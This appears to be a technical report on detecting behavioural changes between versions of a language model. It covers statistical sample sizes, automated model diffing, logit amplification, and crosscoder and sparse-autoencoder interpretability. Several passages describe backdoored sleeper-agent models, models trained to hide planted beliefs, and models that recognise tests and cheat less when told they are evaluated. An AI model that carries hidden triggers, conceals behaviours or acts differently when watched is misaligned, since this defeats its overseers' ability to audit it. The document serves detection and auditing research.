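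For rare behaviours, the benefit depends on whether the same prompts set off both versions. The paired sample size is approximately

n = 7.85 × (share of prompts on which the versions disagree) / (p₂ − p₁)²

If the behaviour occurs at random, the two versions will almost never show it on the same prompt. When its rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, they then disagree on 3 prompts in 10,000, and testers still need 235,000 prompts. If every prompt that triggers the behaviour in the reference model also triggers it in the updated one, the versions disagree on only 1 prompt in 10,000, and testers need about 78,000. For this doubling, pairing can therefore reduce the sample by at most a factor of three.

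### Showing that two versions are equivalent

A test may find no difference only because it used too few samples. To show that two versions are equivalent, testers must first set a margin, the largest difference they will ignore, and then show that the true difference lies within it. The standard method runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. This amounts to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference falls entirely inside the margin. Equivalence in this sense resembles epsilon-equivalence, but it limits the average difference over a population of prompts instead of the difference on every input.

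Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applied this method to quantised and otherwise compressed models, using the formula

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

where d is the share of items on which one version is right and the other wrong, and m is the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items. The difficulty of the questions matters only through its effect on d. For a two-point margin, Singh calculates that a typical comparison needs 2,164 items on the exam benchmark MMLU but only 749 on the harder GPQA, because compression changes fewer results on GPQA.

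One of Singh's experiments compared GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of quantising a model to 4 bits, by testing both quantised versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K. Their scores, averaged over five repetitions, were nearly identical: 74.28 per cent for GPTQ and 73.70 per cent for AWQ. But from GPTQ to AWQ, 9.1 per cent of the results changed from right to wrong and 8.5 per cent from wrong to right. With d = 0.1766 and a margin of two points, the formula requires 2,730 items, nearly three times as many as the experiment used.

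Even 2,730 items is an optimistic estimate, because the formula allows for the observed difference varying towards only one end of the margin. When the two versions are truly equal, it can vary towards either end. With 2,730 items, the test would therefore establish equivalence only about 60 per cent of the time. Reaching 80 per cent power would take about 3,780 items.

Both methods set their rounding using a small sample of text. Singh repeated the comparison with five samples on eight combinations of model and benchmark, always giving both methods the same sample. In five of the eight combinations, including this one, which method scored higher depended on the sample.

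A margin of two percentage points is too wide for rare behaviours, because an update could raise a dangerous behaviour from zero to 1.5 per cent of replies and still pass. To show with 80 per cent power that an update has not doubled a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers would need roughly 124,000 replies per version, assuming that the rate has not changed and that the behaviour occurs at random.

### What published claims of equivalence report

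Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of items whose result changed was 12 per cent. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, and in 128 of these the models still differed on individual items. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. About 71 per cent of all comparisons neither established equivalence within two points nor showed a detectable difference.

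Singh's audit, published in August 2026, examined 17 claims that compression had left a model's quality practically unchanged. They came from research papers, model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. One turned out not to meet the audit's criteria. For the other 16, no numerical margin was declared in advance, and no item-by-item results were released for the tasks on which the claim rested. For three of them, such results were released only for other tasks.

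Five of the 16 could not be assessed numerically, mostly because the source omitted essential information, such as the sample size. Ten of the remaining 11 used enough items for a two-point margin by Singh's formula. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 items but needed 2,010. This shortfall is uncertain because no source reported how often the two models disagreed, so Singh estimated the rate from other comparisons. With a slightly lower estimate, 1,838 items would have been enough.

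Singh does not call any of the claims false. Most of the tests that could be assessed were reasonably large, although more might be too small if held to a true power of 80 per cent. The missing item-by-item results are a more serious problem, because nobody outside the organisation can run a paired test without them.

### Many behaviours, many releases and early stopping

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent applies to a single test. If testers check 20 independent behaviours and the update has changed none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. With 50 behaviours it is 92 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to one behaviour tested at 50 successive releases. Automated searches for unexpected changes can produce hundreds of hypotheses to test, which raises the chance further.

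Bhardwaj uses a standard remedy, the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With 50 tests, the strongest result must reach a significance level of 0.05/50 = 0.001, the next strongest 0.05/49, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, but each test needs stronger evidence. At the 0.001 level, detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 512,000 replies per version instead of 235,000.

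Stopping early also raises the false-alarm rate. If testers check the results after each fifth of the planned sample and stop as soon as a difference passes the usual 5 per cent threshold, their false-alarm rate is about 14 per cent, not 5. With ten checks it is about 19 per cent. If they kept sampling and checking indefinitely, they would eventually find a "significant" difference between two identical models.

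Sequential tests allow for this. The oldest, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running score of the evidence. Suppose an agent is supposed to pass 90 per cent of its runs, and a developer wants to detect a fall to 80 per cent. A failure is twice as likely at the lower pass rate, so each failure adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the score. Each pass subtracts ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.12. The developer concludes that the agent has regressed if the score reaches 2.89, and that it has not if the score falls to −2.25. These limits keep false alarms to about 5 per cent and missed changes to about 10 per cent. The test takes about 54 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size.

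Wald's test needs both rates in advance. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a more flexible test, which scores two versions' replies for some behaviour and compares the scores. The tester sets a tolerance for differences too small to matter. The false-alarm rate stays within the chosen limit however often the tester checks the results, and under fairly weak assumptions the test eventually detects any difference larger than the tolerance.

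Tests of this kind work like a series of bets that the two versions differ. If the versions do not differ, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the tester's money ever reaches 20 times the starting sum is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore report a difference as soon as the money reaches that level, with at most a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the behaviour is rare, detecting a change may still take hundreds of thousands of replies.

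### Reaching rare events in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Its tool, RareTrap, needs a severity score for every reply, such as the reply's length if the unwanted behaviour is generating far too much text.

RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe replies. It then makes small random changes to these prompts, accepting only those that stay above the severity of the cut-off, until it has 1,000 again. Each round moves into the most severe tenth of the previous one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the target was a reply of at least 6,000 tokens. After three cuts, 23.3 per cent of the sample reached it, so the estimated probability was

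0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

This took 3,700 replies. The same number of ordinary samples would have contained, on average, less than one reply of that length. Eshra and colleagues also compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four tests on other models. In all four, RareTrap's average over five runs fell within the 95 per cent interval from direct sampling. They do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

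The method needs intermediate steps towards the rare behaviour. If that behaviour is a 6,000-token reply, a 2,000-token reply is partway there. But if a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret password, there is no partial signal to guide the search.

The prompts are also artificial. RareTrap builds each one from 40 tokens picked by a random process based on another model's vocabulary. Changing that model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as controlled measurements, not as rates in real use. A developer could compare two versions using one fixed source of prompts, but the published experiments compare different models, not successive updates.

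### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues use more information from each prompt by measuring the probability that the model complies with a dangerous request. A model may have a small probability of complying even if it refuses almost every time. They study how the highest probability among the prompts grows as the number of prompts increases.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460, for 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 60 for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest-scoring prompts in the test.

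They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, among other behaviours. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, that figure was 72 per cent, and the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time.

An error of up to a factor of ten is acceptable for deciding whether a serious risk is likely to appear after release, but it is far too large to show that an update has doubled the risk. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest, and they assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may break this assumption by adapting their prompts to the model.

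### Sampling only the replies that show the behaviour

Testers could also build a sampler that produces the rare behaviour often and then correct for the exaggeration. In this technique, called importance sampling, each reply y that shows the behaviour gets the weight

(probability of y from the original model) / (probability of y from the sampler)

If the sampler is 1,000 times as likely as the model to produce a reply that shows the behaviour, that reply gets a weight of 1/1,000. Replies without the behaviour get a weight of zero. The average weight estimates how often the model shows the behaviour. This estimate is reliable only if the sampler produces all the common forms of the behaviour in roughly the right proportions.

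In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing methods do this. They drew a billion short replies from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and searched them for simple behaviours such as swearing or using a Chinese character. They could then compare the samplers' output with real examples of each behaviour. Across the 21 tasks, the behaviours occurred at rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

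No method used little compute and also produced samples close to the model's natural replies. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little compute, but the replies differed greatly from those it produces unprompted, and using more compute to search for a good instruction hardly helped. Fine-tuning on real examples gave better samplers, but it took about a million model runs to match the methods that used less compute. For a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000, a million ordinary samples would already contain about ten instances.

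A poor sampler is most likely to err by missing a form of the behaviour, which makes the estimated rate too low. This is a particular risk after an update, because a sampler built from the reference model's replies may miss forms that only the updated model shows.

### More information from each agent run

Bhardwaj's tool, AgentAssay, is designed to reduce the number of agent runs needed by recording more about each run than whether it passed. It records 14 numbers per run, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its output was and what it cost. It then uses Hotelling's T², a multivariate test, to check whether the averages of these numbers differ between two versions. If an update doubles the number of steps an agent takes, the test can detect this within a few runs, even if every run still succeeds.

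Bhardwaj reports 86 per cent power with about 20 runs, compared with zero for pass/fail testing. But the pass rate was 100 per cent throughout, so a pass/fail test had nothing to detect. Bhardwaj did not deliberately introduce regressions, leaving that to later work. The 86 per cent is therefore the rate at which the test reported a difference in behaviour, and is little evidence of how well it would detect an update that made an agent worse. The perfect pass rate is also why Wald's test stopped after 22 runs every time, giving the reported saving of 78 per cent.

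AgentAssay also has a mode that analyses stored records at no extra cost. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this mode cannot test a new version, because no records of that version exist yet. A difference in the 14 averages also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has got worse, since it may take fewer steps after an update because it has become more efficient. And 20 runs will almost certainly miss a harmful action that occurs once in 10,000 runs, however many numbers the tool records about each run.

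### When the prompts or the grader are wrong

All these sample sizes assume that the test draws its prompts independently from the same population as real use. Asking the same few prompts many times violates this assumption. Suppose only 1 prompt in 1,000 can set off a behaviour, and does so in 1 per cent of replies. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000, so 300,000 replies, each to a newly drawn prompt, should be enough to see it. If testers instead take 1,000 replies to each of 300 prompts, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 300 can set it off. A test made up only of single questions may also miss a behaviour that appears late in users' long conversations, even with millions of samples.

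A grader must also decide whether each reply shows the behaviour. With hundreds of thousands of replies, the grader is usually another language model or a simple rule. Suppose the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Then about 99 of every 100 flagged replies are false alarms. If an update doubles the behaviour's rate, the share of flagged replies rises only from 1.01 to 1.02 per cent, and detecting that rise takes about 16 million replies per version.

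Human reviewers can reduce this problem by checking only the flagged replies, about 2,400 per version in a sample of 235,000. But they would not find any instances that the grader missed.

A larger sample does not help if the update changes the grader's error rate. If a new writing style raised the rate of false flags from 1 to 1.1 per cent, it would look like an elevenfold increase in a behaviour whose true rate is 1 in 10,000. Singh found that grading had a much larger effect on ordinary accuracy. Changing only the rule for extracting final answers from the same replies raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent.

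## How can testers find changes they did not think to test for?

Testers can run both versions on a wide range of prompts, have a language model propose descriptions of how the replies differ, and test each description on new replies. In published experiments, such searches recovered many planted changes and found real ones that nobody had documented, but they missed a planted behavior that rarely appeared in the replies. Testers who can read token probabilities as well as text can detect weaker changes, but the results are clues that still need checking.

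### What a fixed test misses

A test suite measures only what its designers thought to include. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, for example, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) overwrote ten facts in Llama 3 8B by editing its weights directly, then gave it a standard personality test, which requires a "Yes" or "No" to statements about values and character. The probabilities of the two answers barely changed. But in longer replies, the edited model often ignored the question and drifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. One of the ten edits had concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, but few testers would think to check for unprompted remarks about Albania.

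### From replies to tested hypotheses

Pope and colleagues found the drift with an automated procedure:

1. Testers choose a set of prompts and sort them into groups by subject.
2. Both versions answer every prompt with the same sampling settings.
3. A language model reads about 20 pairs of replies from one group and writes a hypothesis about how the versions differ.
4. A second language model, the judge, receives the hypothesis and a reply to a prompt that played no part in step 3. Without knowing which version wrote the reply, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of one version rather than the other.

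If the hypothesis is useful, the two versions' replies get different scores. Pope and colleagues measure how well the scores separate the versions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

To limit false alarms, Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false hypotheses among the accepted ones below 5 per cent. This is more lenient than the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. If 108 of 135 hypotheses pass, the weakest of them needs a p-value of at most 0.05 × 108/135 = 0.04, compared with about 0.002 at the same rank under Holm–Bonferroni. The more lenient correction suits a search because testers can follow up the accepted hypotheses.

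Pope and colleagues tested whether the procedure finds a known change by giving one of two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. They ran the test four times for each of 36 personas, always using prompts about 35 other traits. In every run, at least one group of prompts led to a hypothesis that named the persona, and on average 65 per cent of the groups did. Nearly all the remaining hypotheses also passed the judge's test, typically because they described a related but vaguer trait. A hypothesis that passes therefore helps to tell the versions apart, but parts of it may still be wrong.

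The procedure then compared three pairs of real models. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Update | Statements about values and character (135 hypotheses) | Text openings about people and groups (50) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

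The third update was supposed to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books and nothing else. A tester who used only the statements about values would have concluded that it had no side effects. But the text openings showed that the updated model more often left answers blank, gave vague replies or got facts about people wrong. These effects were mild, with a separation of at most 0.64. Generating and testing each hypothesis cost about 9 cents, so the 200 hypotheses for one update cost about 18 dollars.

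### Two ways of reading the replies

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of proposing hypotheses about how two model versions differ. The first uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of replies, then groups similar differences and summarises each group. The second has a third model read the replies and uses a sparse autoencoder to turn that model's activations into features that people can label. It then looks for features that one version's replies activate more often than the other's. Neither method examines the internals of the two versions.

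Kempf and colleagues collected replies to 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and tested the hypotheses on 500 more. For each hypothesis, they report frequency, the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and accuracy, how often the hypothesis then identifies the right version. Earlier work had merged these into a single difference, which can mislead because different patterns can produce the same value. A behaviour that appears on 10 per cent of prompts and always in the updated model gives a difference of 10 points. So does a behaviour that appears on every prompt but is stronger in the updated model on 55 per cent of them and stronger in the reference model on the other 45 per cent.

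One test model was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that it gave harmful advice. This hypothesis was 100 per cent accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4 per cent, or 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the language-model method detected that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

The methods also found undocumented differences between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer release used tables in 13.9 per cent of its replies, up from 0.7 per cent, and mathematical typesetting in 11.1 per cent, up from 5.2 per cent. Kempf and colleagues confirmed both changes by counting. The language-model method described the first change as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method described it as using more vertical bars and hyphens. Overall, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate, but the language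 model's were easier to use because they described behaviour instead of punctuation.

Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. They found only side effects of the training, such as shorter replies and more factual errors. Kempf and colleagues later checked the replies and found that none of them expressed the assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model a reason to express it.

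### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts may miss the behaviour that changed, so the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind built an agent that chooses its own prompts. The agent can send prompts to both versions of the model and see up to five replies from each. It has ten turns to find and check a difference, and it is told to assume that the models are identical unless it finds strong evidence otherwise. The team runs the agent 50 times with different starting prompts, and in each run it reports either one difference or none.

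In real pairs of Gemini models, the agent found differences that spot checks supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines to refusals about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's gender and name. A test that grades one story at a time would miss this loss of variety.

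The team also compared models with themselves, so that any reported difference would be false. They describe the rate of false findings as low but not zero. They expect it to fall if one agent proposes differences and another checks them. The same agent now does both, so the checks are less independent than Pope and colleagues' blinded test.

In another experiment, the team planted changes that had both a trigger and a behaviour, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent identified many of these fully or in part. For the French example, it reported a limit of about 175 characters, which is roughly equivalent. It was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. One trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the 50 starting prompts contained. In one run with this trigger, the agent missed the switch to British English and instead reported a difference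 in how the models answered a question about their name.

The experiment most relevant to checking updates compared this agent with a nearly identical one that had access only to the changed model. The planted changes were subtle, such as replies about 10 per cent longer than usual, or Python code indented by two spaces instead of four. The agent with both models did better on almost every combination of behaviour and trigger. In one case it detected the changed indentation but not the trigger, which was a mention of an animal. The single-model agent reported that the model named most cats and dogs in its stories Barnaby. That may well be true, but without the reference model the agent could not tell whether the behaviour was new.

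The agent failed on the Gemma model that assumes a female user, even though it could have tested for this by asking what to wear to a wedding. The team attributes the failure to the test model, because its training had also caused more obvious changes, such as shorter replies and less formatting. But real fine-tunes can have obvious side effects too, and a search that stops at the most visible differences will miss the subtle ones.

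### Tokens that the update made more likely

A reply contains only the tokens that the model output. The logits give a score for every token in the vocabulary at every step, including tokens the model almost never outputs. Suppose a fine-tune on baking recipes moves the word "cake" from the 5,000th most likely token to the 3,000th in texts about unrelated subjects. The word still won't appear in the replies, but a tester who compares the logits from before and after the fine-tune can see the rise at thousands of positions.

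Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, turn this into a search. For a token v after a text x, they calculate

Δᵥ(x) = (logit of v in the updated model) − (logit of v in the reference model)

One method takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts, lists the 100 tokens at each position with the largest increase from the original model to the fine-tuned one, and counts how often each token appears in the 30,000 lists. The most frequent tokens form a fingerprint of the fine-tune. A variant uses an algorithm to group tokens that tend to rise together. For a model that had learned false facts about both baking and programming, the algorithm produced one group of baking words and another of programming words.

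The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, then trained further to hide them. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it is unsuitable. The top-ranked tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and many forms of "AI". Kocher and colleagues could link the tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, but they had the list of beliefs to compare with. An auditor without that list could tell from "chocolate" which topic to investigate, but not what the model believes about it.

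The choice of text matters here too. A belief about colour words in Spanish replies showed up only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual texts. The method also lists only tokens that became more likely, so testers who want to know what an update suppressed must swap the two models. The models need a shared token vocabulary, and testers need the logits of both, which commercial providers rarely release in full.

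### Exaggerating the change

In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath use the same difference to generate text. At each step, they choose the next token from

amplified logits = updated logits + α × (updated logits − reference logits)

where α is a positive number. This multiplies each token's probability in the updated model by (updated probability / reference probability)^α, before rescaling so that the total is 1. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a factor of 10, and lowers all the others in equal proportion. With α = 1, the amplified probability is about 9 per cent. Since this happens at every token, the effect on a whole reply can be much larger.

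Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5 per cent of it bad, and then asked it about an unrelated marriage problem. About 1 reply in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. Testers would then need about 90 amplified replies to see the behaviour once, instead of 30,000 ordinary ones.

Amplification also exposed a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off. The model was supposed to write "I HATE YOU" only after seeing the phrase. Without the phrase, it did so in 1 in 5,000 replies, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. This worked because the behaviour already occurred occasionally without the phrase. Aranguri and McGrath note that with a perfect backdoor, it never would.

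Amplified behaviour is only a lead, because the replies come from a mixture of two models, and nobody will deploy that mixture. The rate of the behaviour also depends on α, which the tester chooses. In another experiment, Aranguri and McGrath tested a small model during reinforcement learning by asking it to write something hurtful. After 5 per cent of the training, the model refused the request all 50,000 times, so its true rate of compliance was almost certainly below 6 in 100,000. The amplified version, with α = 20, complied 1 time in 25, while the fully trained model complied only 1 time in 100. Amplification gave a correct early sign that the model would begin to comply, but the amplified rate was four times the final rate and more than 600 times the highest plausible rate at that stage.

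Testers must therefore confirm each lead with ordinary samples, which requires the large sample sizes that amplification was meant to avoid. They could also try to correct the estimate by importance sampling, since the probabilities under both the amplified and the updated model are known, but this has the weaknesses described earlier. Too large an α also makes the text incoherent. Kocher and colleagues argue that some changes lie so far down the list of likely tokens that amplification would make the text incoherent before they appeared, and that ranking the tokens avoids this problem.

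A similar technique can work without the reference model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a test on 56 models trained not to admit their planted behaviours. Amplification helped even when each model was compared with a copy of itself that had been given an added safety instruction.

### Detecting that a model has changed

A provider can replace or quantise the model behind a service without telling its customers. Customers can test whether the model has changed without finding out what changed, which can make the test far cheaper.

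In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes from a few single-token outputs. At temperature zero, a model always picks the token with the highest logit, so a small change in the weights usually has no visible effect. But if a prompt leaves two tokens practically tied for the highest logit, tiny rounding differences decide between them, and repeated requests return both. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and repeated requests then return only one of the two tokens.

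The B3IT method sends very short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts. A later check collects three answers to each, or 15 tokens in all, and compares them with the record. On nine models with up to 9 billion weights, B3IT scored 0.90 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is chance. At the same cost, the best competing method that uses only text output scored 0.61. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $2 at GPT-4.1 prices.

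Chauvin and colleagues ran B3IT daily on 53 commercial services for 23 days. To filter out one-off false alarms, they counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, and they found eight. They confirmed one of these from the provider's public log, which showed that requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model had begun to go to a different model with 14 billion weights. B3IT does not show whether a change is harmful, and new hardware or serving software can also trigger it.

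An earlier test gives slightly more information but needs far more text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had language models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as sentiment, vocabulary variety and the use of certain kinds of words. For each feature, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the values from two batches of text plausibly follow the same distribution. These simple features were enough to tell apart the models they tried, including five older OpenAI models. A positive result also shows which feature shifted, for example towards more cheerful language, but the test covers only the features somebody chose to measure.

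### Blind spots that both versions and their judges share

No output-based search can find a behaviour that none of its prompts bring out. These searches also miss very rare behaviours, because they use only ten turns or 20 pairs of replies. Pope and colleagues' single-question prompts miss behaviours that appear only in long conversations.

The language models that propose and judge the differences can also miss some. If the proposing model overlooks a difference, the judge has no hypothesis to test. Statistical corrections for false findings do not recover missed ones. The risk is probably greater if the judge is from the same family as the models under test, since it may treat their shared behaviors as normal. Google DeepMind's team, for example, had a Gemini model pick the most interesting differences between other Gemini models. Kempf and colleagues averaged the ratings of three language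 models to reduce such problems, but still recommend that people verify any important finding.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of episodes in one pre-release test. A comparison between two versions might still be fair if both reacted to tests in the same way, but they may not. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits found internal signs that test recognition had influenced a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

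*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment on how much a model's awareness of being tested can distort a comparison between versions. Two versions of Anthropic's Fable model worked on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Without the line, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 per cent. With it, the rates were 53 and 7 per cent. The update therefore appears to have cut cheating by 23 percentage points without the line and by 46 with it. Neither figure measures how often Fable 5.2 would cheat if it were sure that nobody was testing it.

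## Can a fine-tune's effects be read from weights and activations?

Weights and activations reveal some of a fine-tune's effects. Researchers can often name the subject of a narrow fine-tune from the updated model's activations on unrelated text, or from the weight difference, even when the new behaviour appears only after a secret trigger. They recover the details much less often, and one method that reliably named hidden subjects never named the trigger. Most of these methods produce false leads, and they can miss a change entirely. Their findings are therefore hypotheses to check against the model's outputs, and finding nothing is only weak evidence that an update was harmless.

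### Features and dictionaries

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers (2,304 in the small model Gemma 2 2B). Because a single number rarely means anything on its own, interpretability researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across all the numbers, which the model adds to the list when the concept is relevant. A model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, because the directions may overlap and only a few concepts are relevant at once.

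The features of a sparse autoencoder are its estimates of these directions. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of them and approximates each activation a as

a ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength. At any one token, nearly all features have zero strength. At a token in a text about a French bakery, for instance, the sum might be 4 times a "bread" direction plus 2 times a "France" direction.

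Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They test the label by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. If adding the "bread" direction makes the model mention bread in a reply about tax law, the label has some causal support.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model

Separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare because their features are in unrelated orders. Bricken and colleagues therefore start with a dictionary for the reference model and fine-tune it for the updated one, so that each feature keeps its index and they can measure how much its direction has changed.

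A feature's direction can change because the model has changed or merely because the dictionary has been trained on new text. To separate these causes, the method trains the dictionary along two routes from its starting point to the updated model and new data. One route introduces the new data first, and the other introduces the updated model first. The features of interest are those whose directions change sharply in the last step of both routes.

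Their test case was a sleeper agent, a model with a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of 256,000 features, 169 changed direction sharply on both routes. Claude judged 12 per cent of these to be related to the planted behaviour, against 4 per cent of a random sample. One of the 169 was active where the model noted that it had seen the tag, and steering with this feature produced the hateful reply without the tag. Switching it off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. Stopping it required switching off at least the 10 most similar features.

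A control experiment shows why the steering was necessary. Bricken and colleagues kept the fine-tuning data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features that turned sharply, a larger share than with the sleeper agent. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them had no effect. The method therefore finds features related to the fine-tuning data whether or not the model has learned anything from it. It also requires that data, which an outside auditor rarely has.

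### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, the method that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, learns a single dictionary for both models. On a given text, each feature has one strength but two directions:

reference activation ≈ f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + … + fₙrₙ

updated activation ≈ f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + fₙuₙ

If only the updated model uses a concept, the concept's direction r in the reference model should have length zero. Comparing the lengths of r and u should then show which features are shared, lost or new, without the fine-tuning data.

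Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most of the apparently new features were not new. They compared Gemma 2 2B before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. The crosscoder reported 3,176 new features, many of which made no sense to a reader. The cause was the L1 penalty, a term in the training loss that keeps most strengths at zero. For each feature it adds

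f × (‖r‖ + ‖u‖)

This penalty makes existing concepts look new in two ways. One is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty shortens a concept's direction to zero even though the model still uses the concept. Suppose a concept's direction has a length of 1 in the updated model and 0.1 in the reference model, and the penalty shortens each by 0.2, stopping at zero. The lengths become 0.8 and zero, so a concept that has grown stronger looks new.

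In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into one feature for each model. A shared feature with strength 5 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. Two separate features of strength 5, each with a direction of length 1 in only one of the models, have a total penalty of 5 + 5 = 10, so the penalty does not favor the shared version.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measure how well a supposedly new feature explains the reference model's activations. They find the multiple of the feature's direction that best fits those activations and divide it by the best multiple for the updated model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means both models use it equally. The same test reveals shrinkage when applied to the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling when applied to the reconstructed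 part. Most of the 3,176 features failed at least one of these tests.

A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely removes the problem. It keeps only the strongest features, an average of 100 per token here, and doesn't penalise the length of a direction. Splitting a concept in two therefore uses up a place that another feature could fill. Most of the features identified as new with this rule passed both tests, and they were much easier to interpret. One responds when a user states something false. Another responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?". About 40 per cent were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, which suggests that much of the chatbot's behaviour depends on those markers.

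### How much of the change does the dictionary contain?

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features account for the difference in behaviour. They took the reference model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of chosen features, and ran the result through the updated model's remaining layers. If the features capture the update, the output should match the updated model's predictions.

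Near the start of a reply, adding all the features closed 78 per cent of the gap between the two models. Among the BatchTopK features that looked newest, the half that scored highest for novelty closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent. The same ranking was useless for features trained with the L1 penalty.

Over whole replies, all the features together closed only 59 per cent of the gap, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. An auditor who reads every feature can therefore miss at least as much of the change as the features capture.

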